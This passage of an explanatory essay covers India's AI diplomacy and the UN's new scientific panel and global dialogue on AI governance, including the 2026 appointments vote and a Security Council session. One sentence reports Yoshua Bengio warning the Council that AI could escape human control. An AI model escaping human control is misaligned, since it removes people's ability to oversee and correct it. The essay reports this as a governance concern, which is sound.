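India has continued to support wider access to AI alongside China in BRICS while belonging to an American group that decides whom to trust with the supply chain. Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar gave that warning to a meeting of Global South countries on the sidelines of the General Assembly in September 2026. Days later he promoted a declaration from that year's BRICS summit that called for making AI resources accessible to all, according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026).

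### The UN's new AI bodies

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025, carrying out what states had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and publish assessments of the evidence, but they cannot tell governments what to do. The resolution does not cover military uses of AI.

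Consensus broke down when the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against the list, and 117 countries voted for it. António Guterres announced the appointments in New Delhi days later and said that the future of AI could not be left to "a handful of countries" or "the whims of a few billionaires" (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). The panel chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as its co-chairs.

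India supports the limits on the panel's role. In a statement after the summit, its Permanent Mission to the UN asked that the panel remain scientific and avoid "becoming a forum for political negotiation or policy prescription". By contrast, governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which gives the findings political weight but also lets governments soften them. A panel of independent experts can write more freely, but governments can ignore it more easily.

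The panel presented a preliminary report at the UN's first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Delegates discussed the opportunities of AI, unequal access, human rights and safety, which critics thought the summits had neglected. The report and the discussions both pointed to a widening gap between what AI can do and the ability to manage its risks, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The dialogue had no power to act on this warning.

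In September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council, and Bengio warned that AI could escape human control and said no country could contain that danger alone. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared global governance. Because the United States has a veto, the Council cannot take binding action while that position lasts. In the meantime China gives up little by supporting shared governance, because nobody can test how much control over its own developers it would accept.

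The Council on Foreign Relations' *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* sees no realistic prospect of a global treaty on AI. It says India used to complain of exclusion from the rooms where others wrote the rules, but today "there are no rooms to join". Akbaruddin's column suggests instead that the rooms still exist, but are smaller and admit countries that offer something the other members need. On chips and minerals the evidence favours him, since India found such a group and joined it within months. But no group of any size yet binds both the United States and China to common limits on the risks that Bengio described to the Security Council.
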